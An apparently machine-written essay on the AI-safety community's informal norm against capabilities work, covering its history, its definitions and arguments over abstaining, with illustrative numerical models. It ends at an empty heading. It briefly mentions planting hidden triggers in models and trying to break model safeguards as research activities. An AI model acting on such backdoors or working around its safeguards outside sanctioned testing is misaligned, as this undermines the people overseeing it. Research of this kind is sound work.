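# The norm against capabilities work in the AI safety community and how it is enforced

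## What the norm asks, of whom, and where it came from

The norm against capabilities work is an informal rule among people who believe that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Under the rule, they should not help make general AI systems more powerful, whether by doing the research, funding it or finding customers for the companies that do it. No organisation issued the rule, and none has the formal power to punish a breach. It spread through blog posts, forum comments and conversations between friends, and became noticeably stronger in 2022 and 2023. The people who hold it disagree about what it covers. Some object only to research on the most powerful models, others to any job at the companies that train them, and at least one widely read writer objects to investing in any AI company that might run short of money.

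### The communities and the companies

Most of the people concerned belong to one or both of two overlapping communities. The first, the rationalists, gathered in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well and why a machine much more intelligent than humans might kill them. Their main meeting place is LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers now publish findings before, or instead of, sending them to a journal. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces MIRI's history back about 25 years.

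Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time. They began with malaria nets and deworming programmes, and now, by Transformer's account, they steer tens of billions of dollars in grants and count AI among their top concerns. They argue with one another on the EA Forum. Many take career advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that takes its name from the rough number of working hours in a career and also runs a job board. Their largest funder in this field is Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving and has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.)

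A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general models. The three that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Writers in 2022 and early 2023 still listed DeepMind and Google Brain separately, and often included FAIR, the research arm of Facebook's parent company.

These groups have close social ties. Transformer suggests that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier company. People who disapprove of capabilities work therefore often disapprove of people they know socially. This makes social sanctions matter more, meaning costs that a community imposes without formal power, such as public criticism, exclusion or loss of reputation.

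### Capabilities work and safety work

In an August 2022 post, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, described capabilities work as research into bigger and better AI, and safety work as the effort to keep AI from becoming dangerous (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Slightly more precisely, capabilities work is research, engineering or business activity whose main *effect* is to make general AI systems more powerful or to bring powerful ones sooner. Safety work is activity whose main *aim* is to reduce the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe. Because one definition depends on effects and the other on aims, a single project can satisfy both, which leads to many disputes.

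Safety work can also improve general capabilities, a side effect called a capabilities externality. Interpretability is the standard example. Researchers in this field try to work out what happens inside a trained model, usually to detect dangerous behaviour, but an engineer who understands a model's insides may also be able to build a better one. Readers argued over how large such gains are in the comments under *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Nate Soares, who then led MIRI. One commenter compared interpretability tools to the debugging tools that speed up work in fields like computer graphics, and concluded that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capabilities research. Another demanded a single example of a leading advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced. He also proposed testing a safety technique by measuring its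 effect on both a general score, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and a safety score, such as how well it finds hidden triggers planted in a model, to see whether only the safety score changes.

A third commenter gave the example of Hyena Hierarchy, a model design intended to handle much longer inputs, whose paper cites interpretability research from Anthropic and elsewhere. This is not a strong example, because a citation doesn't show that the research was a decisive influence, and the commenter conceded that the design might not deliver what its paper promised. But the proposed measurement is also incomplete, because it captures a technique's effect on the model the researcher is studying and would miss an idea that someone at another company uses two years later.

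### A norm, as opposed to an opinion

Plenty of people in these circles disapprove of capabilities work. That alone does not make a norm, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a way of telling the difference. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she lists four conditions: contingency, conditional preference, empirical expectations and normative expectations. Take a rule R, a kind of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies in S (contingency), and prefer to follow R in S (conditional preference) *on condition that* they believe two things:

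- enough other members of P follow R in S (empirical expectations);
- enough other members of P expect them to follow R in S, and may penalise them if they do not (normative expectations; the penalty is optional).

The norm exists once enough people have the conditional preference, but people follow it only when enough of them also hold the two beliefs. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* describes these as a first-order belief about what others will do and a second-order belief about what ought to be done. Here, P is the AI safety community, S is, for example, a job offer from OpenAI's model-training team, and R is "turn it down".

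The most important word in the definition is "condition". Bicchieri brushes her teeth every morning whether or not anyone else does, so tooth-brushing is a habit, not a norm. A person may also follow a moral rule regardless of what others do. She reserves the term "social norm" for situations where narrow self-interest conflicts with a joint gain. Many people worried about AI face that conflict when they consider a job at a frontier company, because the work is interesting and, according to Transformer, the median technical salary at OpenAI is about five times the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student.

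*Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, which Rob Bensinger wrote in December 2022, paraphrases the views of Soares, one of the rule's best-known advocates. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) It argues that an individual who declines to speed up AGI development helps the world *even if nobody else reciprocates*, because every small delay gives humanity more time. Because this reason is unconditional, a community made up entirely of people who reasoned like Soares would have no social norm in Bicchieri's sense, only a moral conviction that everyone happened to share. From outside, it would look exactly like a community with a strong norm.

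So the number of people who stay away from capabilities work does not show whether a norm exists. Bicchieri argues that when people do not do something, an observer cannot tell whether a rule stopped them without also asking what they believe. Opinion polls are not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* faults accounts that look only at behaviour and accounts that look only at normative beliefs, because each explains at best part of why people conform. A poll in which most members call capabilities work wrong records their own opinions. To find a norm, one would have to ask them what they think *other* members do, what they think other members expect of them, and whether they would take a capabilities job if those expectations vanished. Bicchieri suggests this last sort of question, with truth-telling as her example. If honest people are asked whether they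 would still tell the truth in a world of systematic liars, their answers show whether their honesty depended on other people's.

Sanctions are evidence that a norm exists, but Bicchieri notes that some norms go unenforced. When people do enforce a norm, the penalties range from gossip to open censure to ostracism. The effort people make to avoid a norm without breaking it is also evidence that it exists. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who avoided the norm of reciprocity by repairing leaking roofs at night, so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. Similarly, if an engineer took a job at an AI company and kept quiet about it at rationalist parties, that would be evidence of a norm against taking such jobs.

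### How far the rule reaches

People who endorse the norm mean at least five different things by it, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

**Avoid particular companies.** On this version, a concerned person may take any job, including capabilities work, if the employer is one of the more careful ones. Bensinger reports that Soares ranked OpenAI about level with DeepMind, perhaps a little behind Anthropic, and all three ahead of Google Brain and FAIR. But Soares did not want anyone to take the ranking as permission. He thought the harm these companies did by bringing AGI closer outweighed whatever they did well, and that all of them should have stopped.

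**Do no capabilities work.** In 2023, Soares addressed his own request to people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully". He exempted alignment researchers (those who try to make AI systems act as people intend) who advance capabilities as a regretted side effect, though he said he would not personally make some of their trade-offs. One commenter objected to the exemption, arguing that nobody likely to read the post would think it was aimed at them, since everyone in the field can describe their work as a regretted side effect of something better. Another reader agreed that the qualifications gave people an excuse, but still expected the post to have some influence.

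Under the **safety roles only** version of the norm, a person may join a frontier company, but only to do safety work. This rules out many jobs that involve no research. A job-hunter who lived outside the United States and had found safety jobs scarce asked about several other jobs under Soares's post: building web interfaces at OpenAI, building infrastructure at a smaller company such as Cohere, working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, joining a start-up whose product runs on OpenAI's models, and doing non-AI engineering at Google. Someone replied that he should build applications of existing models, avoid advancing the frontier, and refuse even interface or infrastructure work at any company that advances it. Soares did not say which of the jobs he considered acceptable.

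One version of the norm asks people not to work at a frontier AI company at all, even on safety. One premise for this version is Soares's view, as Bensinger paraphrases it, that capabilities work almost entirely determines OpenAI's effect on the world. If so, a safety researcher there does a little good at a company that does much more harm. Soares does not conclude that safety staff should leave, and he credits OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with a clearer alignment effort than their rivals.

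**The norm also covers funding and promotion.** In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rated how bad various activities are at a reader's request. He called both doing and funding capabilities research "maximally bad", and said that which was worse depended only on the scale of the work. Building products on existing models was less bad, though he worried more about promising products because they help the companies attract money. Spreading excitement about AI was "not great". He had no objection to using the models for everyday tasks, and he thought trying to break their safeguards was generally good because it teaches people more about controlling the systems than about strengthening them. He advised readers not to buy shares in any company that could be short of funds. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and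 Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they spend, but explicitly excluded Facebook from it.

The last version differs from the others more in kind than in degree. Someone could refuse to invest in AI and still work on safety at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's list doesn't rule that out, though he warns in the same post that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities. A few people go further and hold back safety research for fear of its side effects. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default.

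The norm mostly binds people who already share the fear behind it. Mowshowitz says his advice on shares would be different for an investor who dismissed the risk and cared only about profit. Soares addresses everyone who is pushing the frontier, whatever they believe, but an engineer who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to care what LessWrong expects of him. The norm's advocates at MIRI want the work to stop only until researchers understand how to do it safely. Soares calls building AGI eventually "imperative", and Bensinger writes that MIRI's leaders would regard never building it as the loss of nearly all the future's value.

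### From a principle about technology to a rule about jobs

The idea behind the rule is older than any of the companies. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He argued that since inventions will probably come sooner or later, people should try to influence their order by delaying the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against danger. Applied to AI, the principle favours safety research over capabilities research, but it is guidance for people who allocate effort and money across a whole field. It does not by itself imply that a particular graduate should refuse a particular job, and for more than a decade many people who accepted the principle did not draw that conclusion.

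Some people doubted that slower AI progress would be safer. Nick Beckstead, who worked on Open Philanthropy's early research into catastrophic risks, argued in 2015 that faster progress towards advanced AI could reduce the total danger, because a world that survived the arrival of AI would have a powerful tool against other threats and would be exposed to them for less time. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) quotes the passage as an example of a view she no longer heard.

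Others thought it better to have influence inside the AI companies. In early 2015, AI researchers and people worried about AI got on unusually well at a conference in Puerto Rico, and OpenAI was founded that December. Yudkowsky thought its founding a serious setback, and Soares agreed. Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant-makers said they expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the most important donors to AI safety, led the round. Even Soares said at the end of 2022 that he was happy OpenAI had at various points had people like Karnofsky on its board. A person could hold all of these views consistently, but members of the community would have had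 trouble finding grounds for what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, the belief that enough other members keep to the rule.

In August 2022, Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do fossil fuel capabilities, and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do fossil fuel safety. They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He said AI safety already worked like this, with two of its biggest teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. He then set out a case for being less friendly, without doing anything violent or illegal. People could agitate for regulation, or "glare a little" at a friend who went into capabilities research instead of getting excited about the friend's new project, which was the usual response.

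Alexander presented the hostile position as an argument that others make and then gave reasons against it, though people often remember the comparison as a call to arms. As Grace summarises them, pressure would slow the most careful companies and leave the field to reckless ones, worldwide agreement looked very hard to reach, and AI researchers were friends whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously. The most useful part of the post for the history of the norm is his assumption that, in 2022, people congratulated a friend who moved into capabilities research. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a later forum post that took its title from his phrase, asked where AI's equivalent of the solar-power enthusiasts was, meaning people who want long-term progress and refuse to accept that it has to come through AGI.

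Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, describes the same year somewhat differently. In her experience, "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already a popular principle among people worried about extinction, but they dismissed any proposal to actively slow AI down, almost as if it were taboo. She cautions that this is one person's view of a large community. The two reports are consistent if people accepted the principle for themselves but felt unable to press it on others. Grace writes that safety people spoke of pushing for slower progress as "defecting" against their friends in AI research, which would have had that effect. She quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who feared that a campaign for regulation would lead AI researchers to see the safety community as enemies and Luddites. Grace criticized this courtesy, which protected capabilities workers from criticism.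 If safety people feared retaliation, she wrote, they should say so and stop describing their silence as a moral duty.

Grace also explained how disapproval might spread. She pointed out that large numbers of people coordinate without treaties all the time, often because something carries a stigma or is "not done". In her most relevant example, political correctness, a core of believers punishes violations, others join in because they fear punishment if they don't, and the norm can persist even though few people accept the reasons for it. Such a norm depends on Bicchieri's second-order expectations, with little first-order conviction. Grace thought that if concern about AI research became fairly widespread, the same dynamics could also discourage many people who didn't share that concern from taking part in the research.

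The tone soon became harsher. Bensinger opened his December 2022 post, published a few days after ChatGPT came out, by welcoming a more candid conversation about AGI and acknowledging that it is awkward to say negative things about people one likes and sometimes works with. Mowshowitz's ranking of bad activities followed early in 2023. Soares published his request in May, though he had drafted it before the Future of Life Institute's March open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He used the kind of language that Alexander had attributed only to a hypothetical activist, writing that pushing the frontier was "highly anti-social" and contributed in expectation to the destruction of everything he knew and loved. Even then, not everybody on LessWrong agreed. One commenter wondered what good the request could do when China exists, and another thought that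 *not* advancing AI was anti-social, because it prolonged misery that a powerful technology might relieve.

By October 2023, some critics of the norm treated it as orthodoxy. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* appeared on LessWrong that month. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take AI to reach a given level of capability. The post criticizes what it calls individual withdrawal, in which a concerned person decides to stay out of AI work, rather than a slowdown agreed among companies or imposed by a government. It describes increasing degrees of withdrawal, first from capabilities work, then from alignment research, then from anything connected with AI, and says that the first "probably" has the most consensus in the community.

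This is decent evidence of normative expectations, since an opponent of the rule had come to believe that most people around him held it. It is weaker evidence that anyone complied. To show that people advocate withdrawal from capabilities work, the post quotes only three people, all prominent: Mowshowitz, Soares and Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture. In the first long reply, a commenter objected that "the alignment community" was not a monolith and argued for deciding case by case. He imagined taking a job at OpenAI to promote safety there, and periodically asking himself what he was actually working on and whether his colleagues were changing his mind in ways he would not endorse.

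## Arguments for and against staying out of capabilities work

The argument for abstaining is that making models more powerful brings dangerous systems sooner, which leaves researchers and governments less time to learn how to control them and makes a catastrophe more likely. On this view, a skilled person who joins an AI company, or who funds or promotes one, adds to that work and so raises the risk a little, whatever they intended.

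80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls this simple argument very powerful. It says the great majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly speed AI up. It adds that the first step holds better for some jobs than for others. Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, probably speeds AI up most. Fine-tuning finished models and building applications probably have less effect, because the next generation of models will depend mostly on scale, data and better algorithms. But good products also attract investment, as Mowshowitz worried.

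The third step is stronger if some safety work has to happen in sequence, so that hiring more people can't speed it up. *A note about differential technological development* calls this resource serial time and uses it to argue against researchers who say their work advances alignment more than capabilities. Its toy model puts AGI 26 years away. If the sequential part of alignment research takes 25 years (a figure used only for illustration), a discovery that brings AGI two years closer leaves too little time to finish it, however much the discovery also speeds up the work that people can do in parallel.

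The fourth step assumes that people would use the extra time well. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, makes a current version of that case in a proposal whose six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The group would do this by slowing research, forcing the companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. This slowdown would bind everybody and last much longer than any delay a few hundred or a few thousand people could cause by turning down jobs.

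### How much one person changes

A rough calculation, in which every input is an assumption, suggests that one more capabilities researcher would bring a given level of AI forward by hours. Suppose that 2,000 researchers would reach that level in five years, and that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their number. Returns then diminish, so doubling the staff would raise the speed by only 41%. One more researcher would raise it by about one part in 4,000, which shortens the five years by about eleven hours. If other people would have done 70% of the newcomer's work anyway, the figure drops to a little over three hours.

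Now suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 abstain and that others do 70% of the work the abstainers would have done. Research then goes at the pace of 1,700 people, which is about 8% slower, and reaches the goal about five months later.

More generally, let $N$ be the number of researchers, $T$ the time to the goal and $r$ the share of a person's work that others would do anyway, and let speed be proportional to $N^a$. One more person brings the goal forward by roughly $a(1-r)T/N$. If $n$ people abstain, they delay it by

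$$T\left[\left(\frac{N}{N-(1-r)n}\right)^{a}-1\right].$$

The first row below uses the assumptions already given, and each later row changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | One more person brings the goal forward by | 1,000 abstainers delay it by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 days | 5 months |
| Others do none of the work | 0.46 days | 25 months |
| Others do 90% of the work | 0.05 days | 1.6 months |
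| Speed proportional to headcount ($a=1$) | 0.27 days | 11 months |
| Speed proportional to the fourth root ($a=0.25$) | 0.07 days | 2.5 months |
| 20,000 researchers | 0.01 days | 2 weeks |
| Goal ten years away | 0.27 days | 10 months |

How much a researcher delays AGI by staying out of capabilities work depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work instead. It also depends on who counts as a researcher. If a shortage of chips is the main constraint on the field, progress might scale with the fourth root of the number of researchers. In the model used here, one person abstaining delays AGI by about 0.14 days, and a thousand people abstaining delay it by about five months. Most of that is the sum of the individual delays, which comes to about four and a half months. Each person's abstention therefore has nearly the same effect whether or not others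 join, which fits Soares's claim that declining to speed up AGI helps even if nobody else reciprocates.

Even three hours might matter because the stakes are so large. If each year of delay lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, three hours of delay lowers it by about 3.4 in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of roughly 30,000 lives. The same calculation can favour taking the job. If a person learns enough at an AI company to later lower the risk by one in 100,000, they more than offset the harm. The calculation doesn't show whether a particular engineer would do more good than harm, and it depends on the figure of one percentage point, which is a guess.

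80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who argued in favour of joining capabilities work. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person enlarges the field by a six-thousandth. The adviser thought this effect much smaller than the benefit to safety of someone who learns from other fields and might later lead a new area or influence an organisation's decisions. The adviser also thought that shortening timelines now does little harm compared with the benefit of being well placed near the critical period, but did not apply the argument to large companies and funders. However, 6,000 may be the wrong number to divide by, because many people at a machine-learning conference do nothing that brings AGI closer, and a new member of a small team that trains the largest models is a bigger share of the work that does.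 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but does not rule it out in every case.

### Would somebody else do the work?

80,000 Hours is not very convinced by the argument that, because thousands of people apply to frontier companies, refusing a job there changes only who does the work. A company usually expects the person it chooses to do the job better than the next candidate would, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another willing worker means that more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to matter much in the decision.

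The first two replies show that replacement is incomplete, but they don't show how incomplete it is. The delay from a thousand abstainers would be two thirds shorter at a replacement rate of 90% than at 70%. The rate probably also falls as more people refuse, since a company that loses hundreds of good engineers has to hire from much further down its list than a company that loses one. The replacement usually leaves another job, and if that job is at another AI company, that company bears part of the loss.

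Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputes the idea that capabilities work is harmless if it would have happened anyway. It argues that markets approach efficiency only when many informed people compete, and few people were working at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT, so researchers can't assume that an idea obvious to them was obvious to everyone. Small contributions would also add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. Because progress grows exponentially for a while, a small early gain could bring catastrophe significantly sooner.

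The last of these claims is weaker than it looks. Suppose that capability doubles every year and that a discovery makes today's best system 5% better. The resulting gap in capability widens every year, but any given dangerous level of capability arrives only about 26 days sooner. It would also arrive 26 days sooner if the discovery came three years later. An early gain moves the date a lot only if it raises the growth rate, for example by attracting money and people.

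### Influence from inside

Someone who accepts that a job speeds up AI may still think a worried employee can do more good inside the company than outside it. The most direct way is to take a safety job. 80,000 Hours points out that safety staff at a frontier company can work with stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues, and that people who design safety policies can reach those who have to follow them. It also thinks a responsible leading company could set an example for others. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" that tied its safety measures to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year. 80,000 Hours attributes this to Anthropic's influence, though the timing is also consistent with all three companies responding to the same pressure from governments and critics.

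Ordinary employees will find it hard to change a company's culture, and 80,000 Hours says that this probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job. The main cautionary cases come from OpenAI. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in autumn 2023, but he returned after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024 several senior members of the team responsible for controlling very advanced AI resigned, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't deliver it. If a board and a dedicated safety team couldn't hold the company to its commitments, a single engineer in another department has little reason to expect to do better.

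Companies can also influence the safety-minded people they employ. Colleagues can wear down an employee's worries without refuting them, and pay that rises with length of service makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction jobs try for other roles, a small version of the drift that Mowshowitz warned about.

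### If the worried people leave

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an October 2023 post against individual withdrawal, mainly argues that if everyone who fears AI stays away, people who don't fear it will build it. It says that "the alignment community" has become so concerned about timelines that its members treat delay as an end in itself and sometimes put it ahead of safety. The post does not oppose slowing AI down in general. But a government ban would cover people whether or not they cared about the risk, while individual withdrawal removes only the most worried, whose involvement the post most favors.

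He lists several downsides of abstaining from capabilities work. In 2023 he thought the first advanced systems would probably come from people who take the danger seriously, and that would no longer be true if those people abstained. Alignment research would shrink, because the companies that worry about risk are the ones that hire alignment researchers, and he thought there were already more qualified people than jobs. The remaining research would suffer from a lack of computing power, know-how and access to the best models, and the people building those models wouldn't be interested in reading it.

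The last drawback of staying out is political. Outsiders see a single field, "AI research", rather than capabilities and safety fields of similar standing, and they judge the danger by what its leading figures say. The author points to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which listed prominent AI researchers ahead of Yudkowsky. He argues that if worried people stopped becoming prominent AI researchers, any government considering a pause would find an expert consensus that none was necessary.

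He argues that withholding alignment research does further harm. Anyone trying to build a safe general intelligence must learn something about building a general intelligence, so researchers who avoid every topic with implications for capabilities will avoid the promising ones. He quotes an admission that MIRI had been "overly cautious with infosec". Its leaders had feared that their way of thinking would spread from alignment researchers to OpenAI, but the speaker came to believe there hadn't been enough evidence for that. He also expects that if people concerned about AI safety keep away from AI investment, AI start-ups and even AI art groups, nobody there will defend that concern. The one benefit he names is slower AI progress. He doesn't estimate its size, and asks readers how much they think all this withdrawal slows AI down.

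If 100 of the 2,000 researchers are worried and all of them leave, then under the earlier assumptions they delay the goal by about two weeks, and the worried share of the field falls from 5% to zero. The post is right about them if they could do more for safety inside the companies than a two-week delay would, but if they would have no influence there, the delay is still better than nothing.

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who had worried about AI researchers coming to see the safety community as enemies, wrote a long reply in the comments. He found the post's tone annoying and its title mocking, and restated its substance as a list of considerations, each of which could be outweighed. He wrote that if fewer people worried about AI risk join AI companies or earn AI doctorates, the companies and prestigious researchers will still exist, but they will get a little less done and a smaller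 share of them will care about the risk. He agreed that companies that pay for a lot of good alignment research are valuable when philanthropists don't pay for enough, though he doubted that alignment research needs the newest models. He thought cautious builders were probably necessary for survival, but said experts disagree strongly about whether they are sufficient. He also wasn't sure that what MIRI kept secret was alignment research.

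He concluded that he should decide case by case, and he applied that to publishing too. If he has an idea that, if true, anyone who builds AGI will have to discover, he keeps it to himself, because someone else will eventually publish it and he can then discuss it freely. He called that a clear win and said he had missed it in the post. He publishes other ideas because he thinks the benefits are larger. He described the process as "super annoying and stressful" and said he would never know whether he had decided correctly, but he still thought it far better than a blanket policy.

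The post replied that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about shortening timelines altogether. It suggested that the worry may have psychological causes, since people dread making things worse more than they enjoy making them better, and feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do. Byrnes thought this advice was confused. He argued that anyone who believes shorter timelines do no harm should say so, and that anyone who believes they do some harm can't sensibly ignore it in every decision, because some actions shorten timelines a lot for a tiny benefit. He also mentioned, without endorsing it, the feeling that it looks hypocritical to build AGI at work and campaign against it in one's free time.

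Other readers disputed the claim about credibility. One argued that a field whose members mostly depend on AI companies for their salaries looks less trustworthy, and that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent professors who warn about AI, are believed partly because they don't work at the leading companies. The author replied that both earned their standing by publishing capabilities research, and that a community that discourages such publication will not produce another Russell. The reader thought this loss would take decades to matter and that AGI would arrive first, and the author agreed that they differed largely over timelines. Another reader pointed out that if many bright people decide capabilities work is wrong, that is itself a change in expert opinion.

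The selection argument also assumes that the replacements wouldn't care about the danger. Commenters under the post argued over a 2022 survey in which 162 machine-learning researchers estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14%. A typical replacement might therefore care somewhat, though perhaps not enough to act on it.

Another reply compares the risks of following and of ignoring theorists who say alignment doesn't need big models. If the theorists are wrong and people follow their advice, alignment research slows, but capabilities research slows more. If they are right and people ignore them, AI speeds up in exchange for safety work that is less useful. The commenter concluded that caution was the better bet. That follows only if abstaining slows capabilities more than alignment, and a person who leaves a safety team at an AI company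 may well slow alignment more.

### Overhangs and the cost of waiting

A slowdown could also make the arrival of powerful AI more abrupt. Chip makers keep producing while AI research pauses, so unused computing power builds up (a "hardware overhang"). When research resumes or catches up, companies can immediately train much larger models. The sudden jump gives society less time to adapt, and researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whom Conjecture quotes on this point, gives overhangs as one of two major reasons for doubting that people should actively slow AI down.

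The size of the overhang depends on the length of the delay. If available computing power doubled every year, a five-month delay would leave companies with only about a third more of it when they reached the goal, while a delay of several years would leave them with far more. The argument also assumes that chip production will continue regardless of AI's progress, but it won't if companies order chips because the latest models sell well. OpenAI has argued that building and releasing AI early gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours notes that Altman's large computing hardware ventures undermine that argument in OpenAI's case, since they would add to the supply of computing power.

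Conjecture rejects Christiano's related argument that if safety researchers refrain from drawing out what existing models can do, people will underestimate AI for longer and then get a shock. It replies that drawing out hidden capabilities is the same activity as discovering new ones. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small circle of hobbyists knew the trick for a few years, and once it became widely known, companies trained models to do it. In Conjecture's view, the trick's obscurity had delayed this. The obscurity may also have led outsiders to underestimate the models of the day, as Christiano's argument would predict.

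Even if AI eventually goes well, people who might have benefited from it will die during a delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A crude calculation shows why the acceptable risk can be so high. Suppose someone with 40 years left would live 1,000 years if AI went well and die at once if it went badly. Their expected life is longer with AI as long as the chance of disaster is below 96%. But by the same reasoning, it would be right to kill nine people in ten so that the tenth could live a thousand years. Most people would find that monstrous, so expected years of life can't be all that matters.

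Bostrom, whose principle of differential technological development was the norm's starting point, warns in an introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the impersonal perspective, which focuses on reducing existential risk rather than on the interests of people now living. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes how much this omission matters. Supporters of the usual argument for delay accept that living people would lose medical advances and some of their lifespan, but treat this loss as negligible beside the value of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, replying to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

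Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI could immediately end all those deaths (a very generous assumption), delaying it by a year would save more present lives than it lost only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much smaller reduction. The threshold per year of delay is the same whether one engineer delays AI by three hours or a treaty delays it by ten years, because the lives lost and the reduction in risk both grow with the length of the delay.

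### Abstaining as a duty

Some people think that if building AGI now endangers everyone, a person must not help, even if someone else would take the job and even if taking it would do some good. 80,000 Hours accepts a mild version of this view. It says that when a person believes the work is harmful overall, common-sense morality gives them a strong reason not to do it, even if it would get done anyway. Philosophically minded members of the community call this sort of rule a deontological bar, meaning that a person shouldn't break it just because doing so seems to have better consequences.

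Consequentialists can still have reasons to keep such rules. Conjecture observes that capabilities work brings investment, papers and prestige, so people will find plausible arguments for it whether or not those arguments are sound. Any group can also act on its own conclusion, and a single group that reasons badly can push the field forward. Conjecture therefore asks for overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities in the name of alignment, but it does not call for an absolute ban.

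In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a dispute in the AI safety movement between people who want to help the least irresponsible companies win and people who want to pause or ban AI research. Some of the second group suspect that supporting any AI company is morally forbidden. He gives the example of one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and another with an 80% chance of taking it over, where backing the second seems like endorsing evil. He also recalls a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they could get away with being 90% as brutal as the average guard.

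Alexander's general test is that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has collapsed so far that a person who kept it would be cooperating while an enemy cheated. He rejects the simpler rule "act as if everyone would follow your rule" because it would require Ukraine to disband its army. He also rejects "don't be the first to break a working norm" because it would let him spread mild misinformation on his blog, where no working norm forbids it. On his own test, he finds the norm against supporting an AI company "pretty thoroughly broken", because the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also can't find another group that is holding back and that people would betray by supporting the better companies. He concludes that neither side is currently crossing a line, but admits that the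 same reasoning would excuse a camp guard who was slightly gentler than the others.

That admission is a serious problem for the test. Another problem is that most of those tens of thousands of employees never believed their work might kill everyone, so they were never party to the norm and can't have broken it. A better test would count the people who do believe this and have taken the jobs anyway.

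A reply to Alexander, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, builds on this difference. Nobody would think it wrong to work for a company that used AI to help puppies, so the rule against such work must depend on the belief that the company may cause extreme harm. The reply argues that this must be the worker's own belief. An engineer who sincerely thinks OpenAI is safe may be badly wrong but breaks no rule, and critics should dispute the belief instead of accusing the engineer of a violation. One commenter objected that rules exist to coordinate people who disagree, and that a rule has to bind people even when they conclude that it gives the wrong answer. If the commenter is right, a person can't escape the rule just by becoming more optimistic after joining.

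### Can people tell safety from capabilities?

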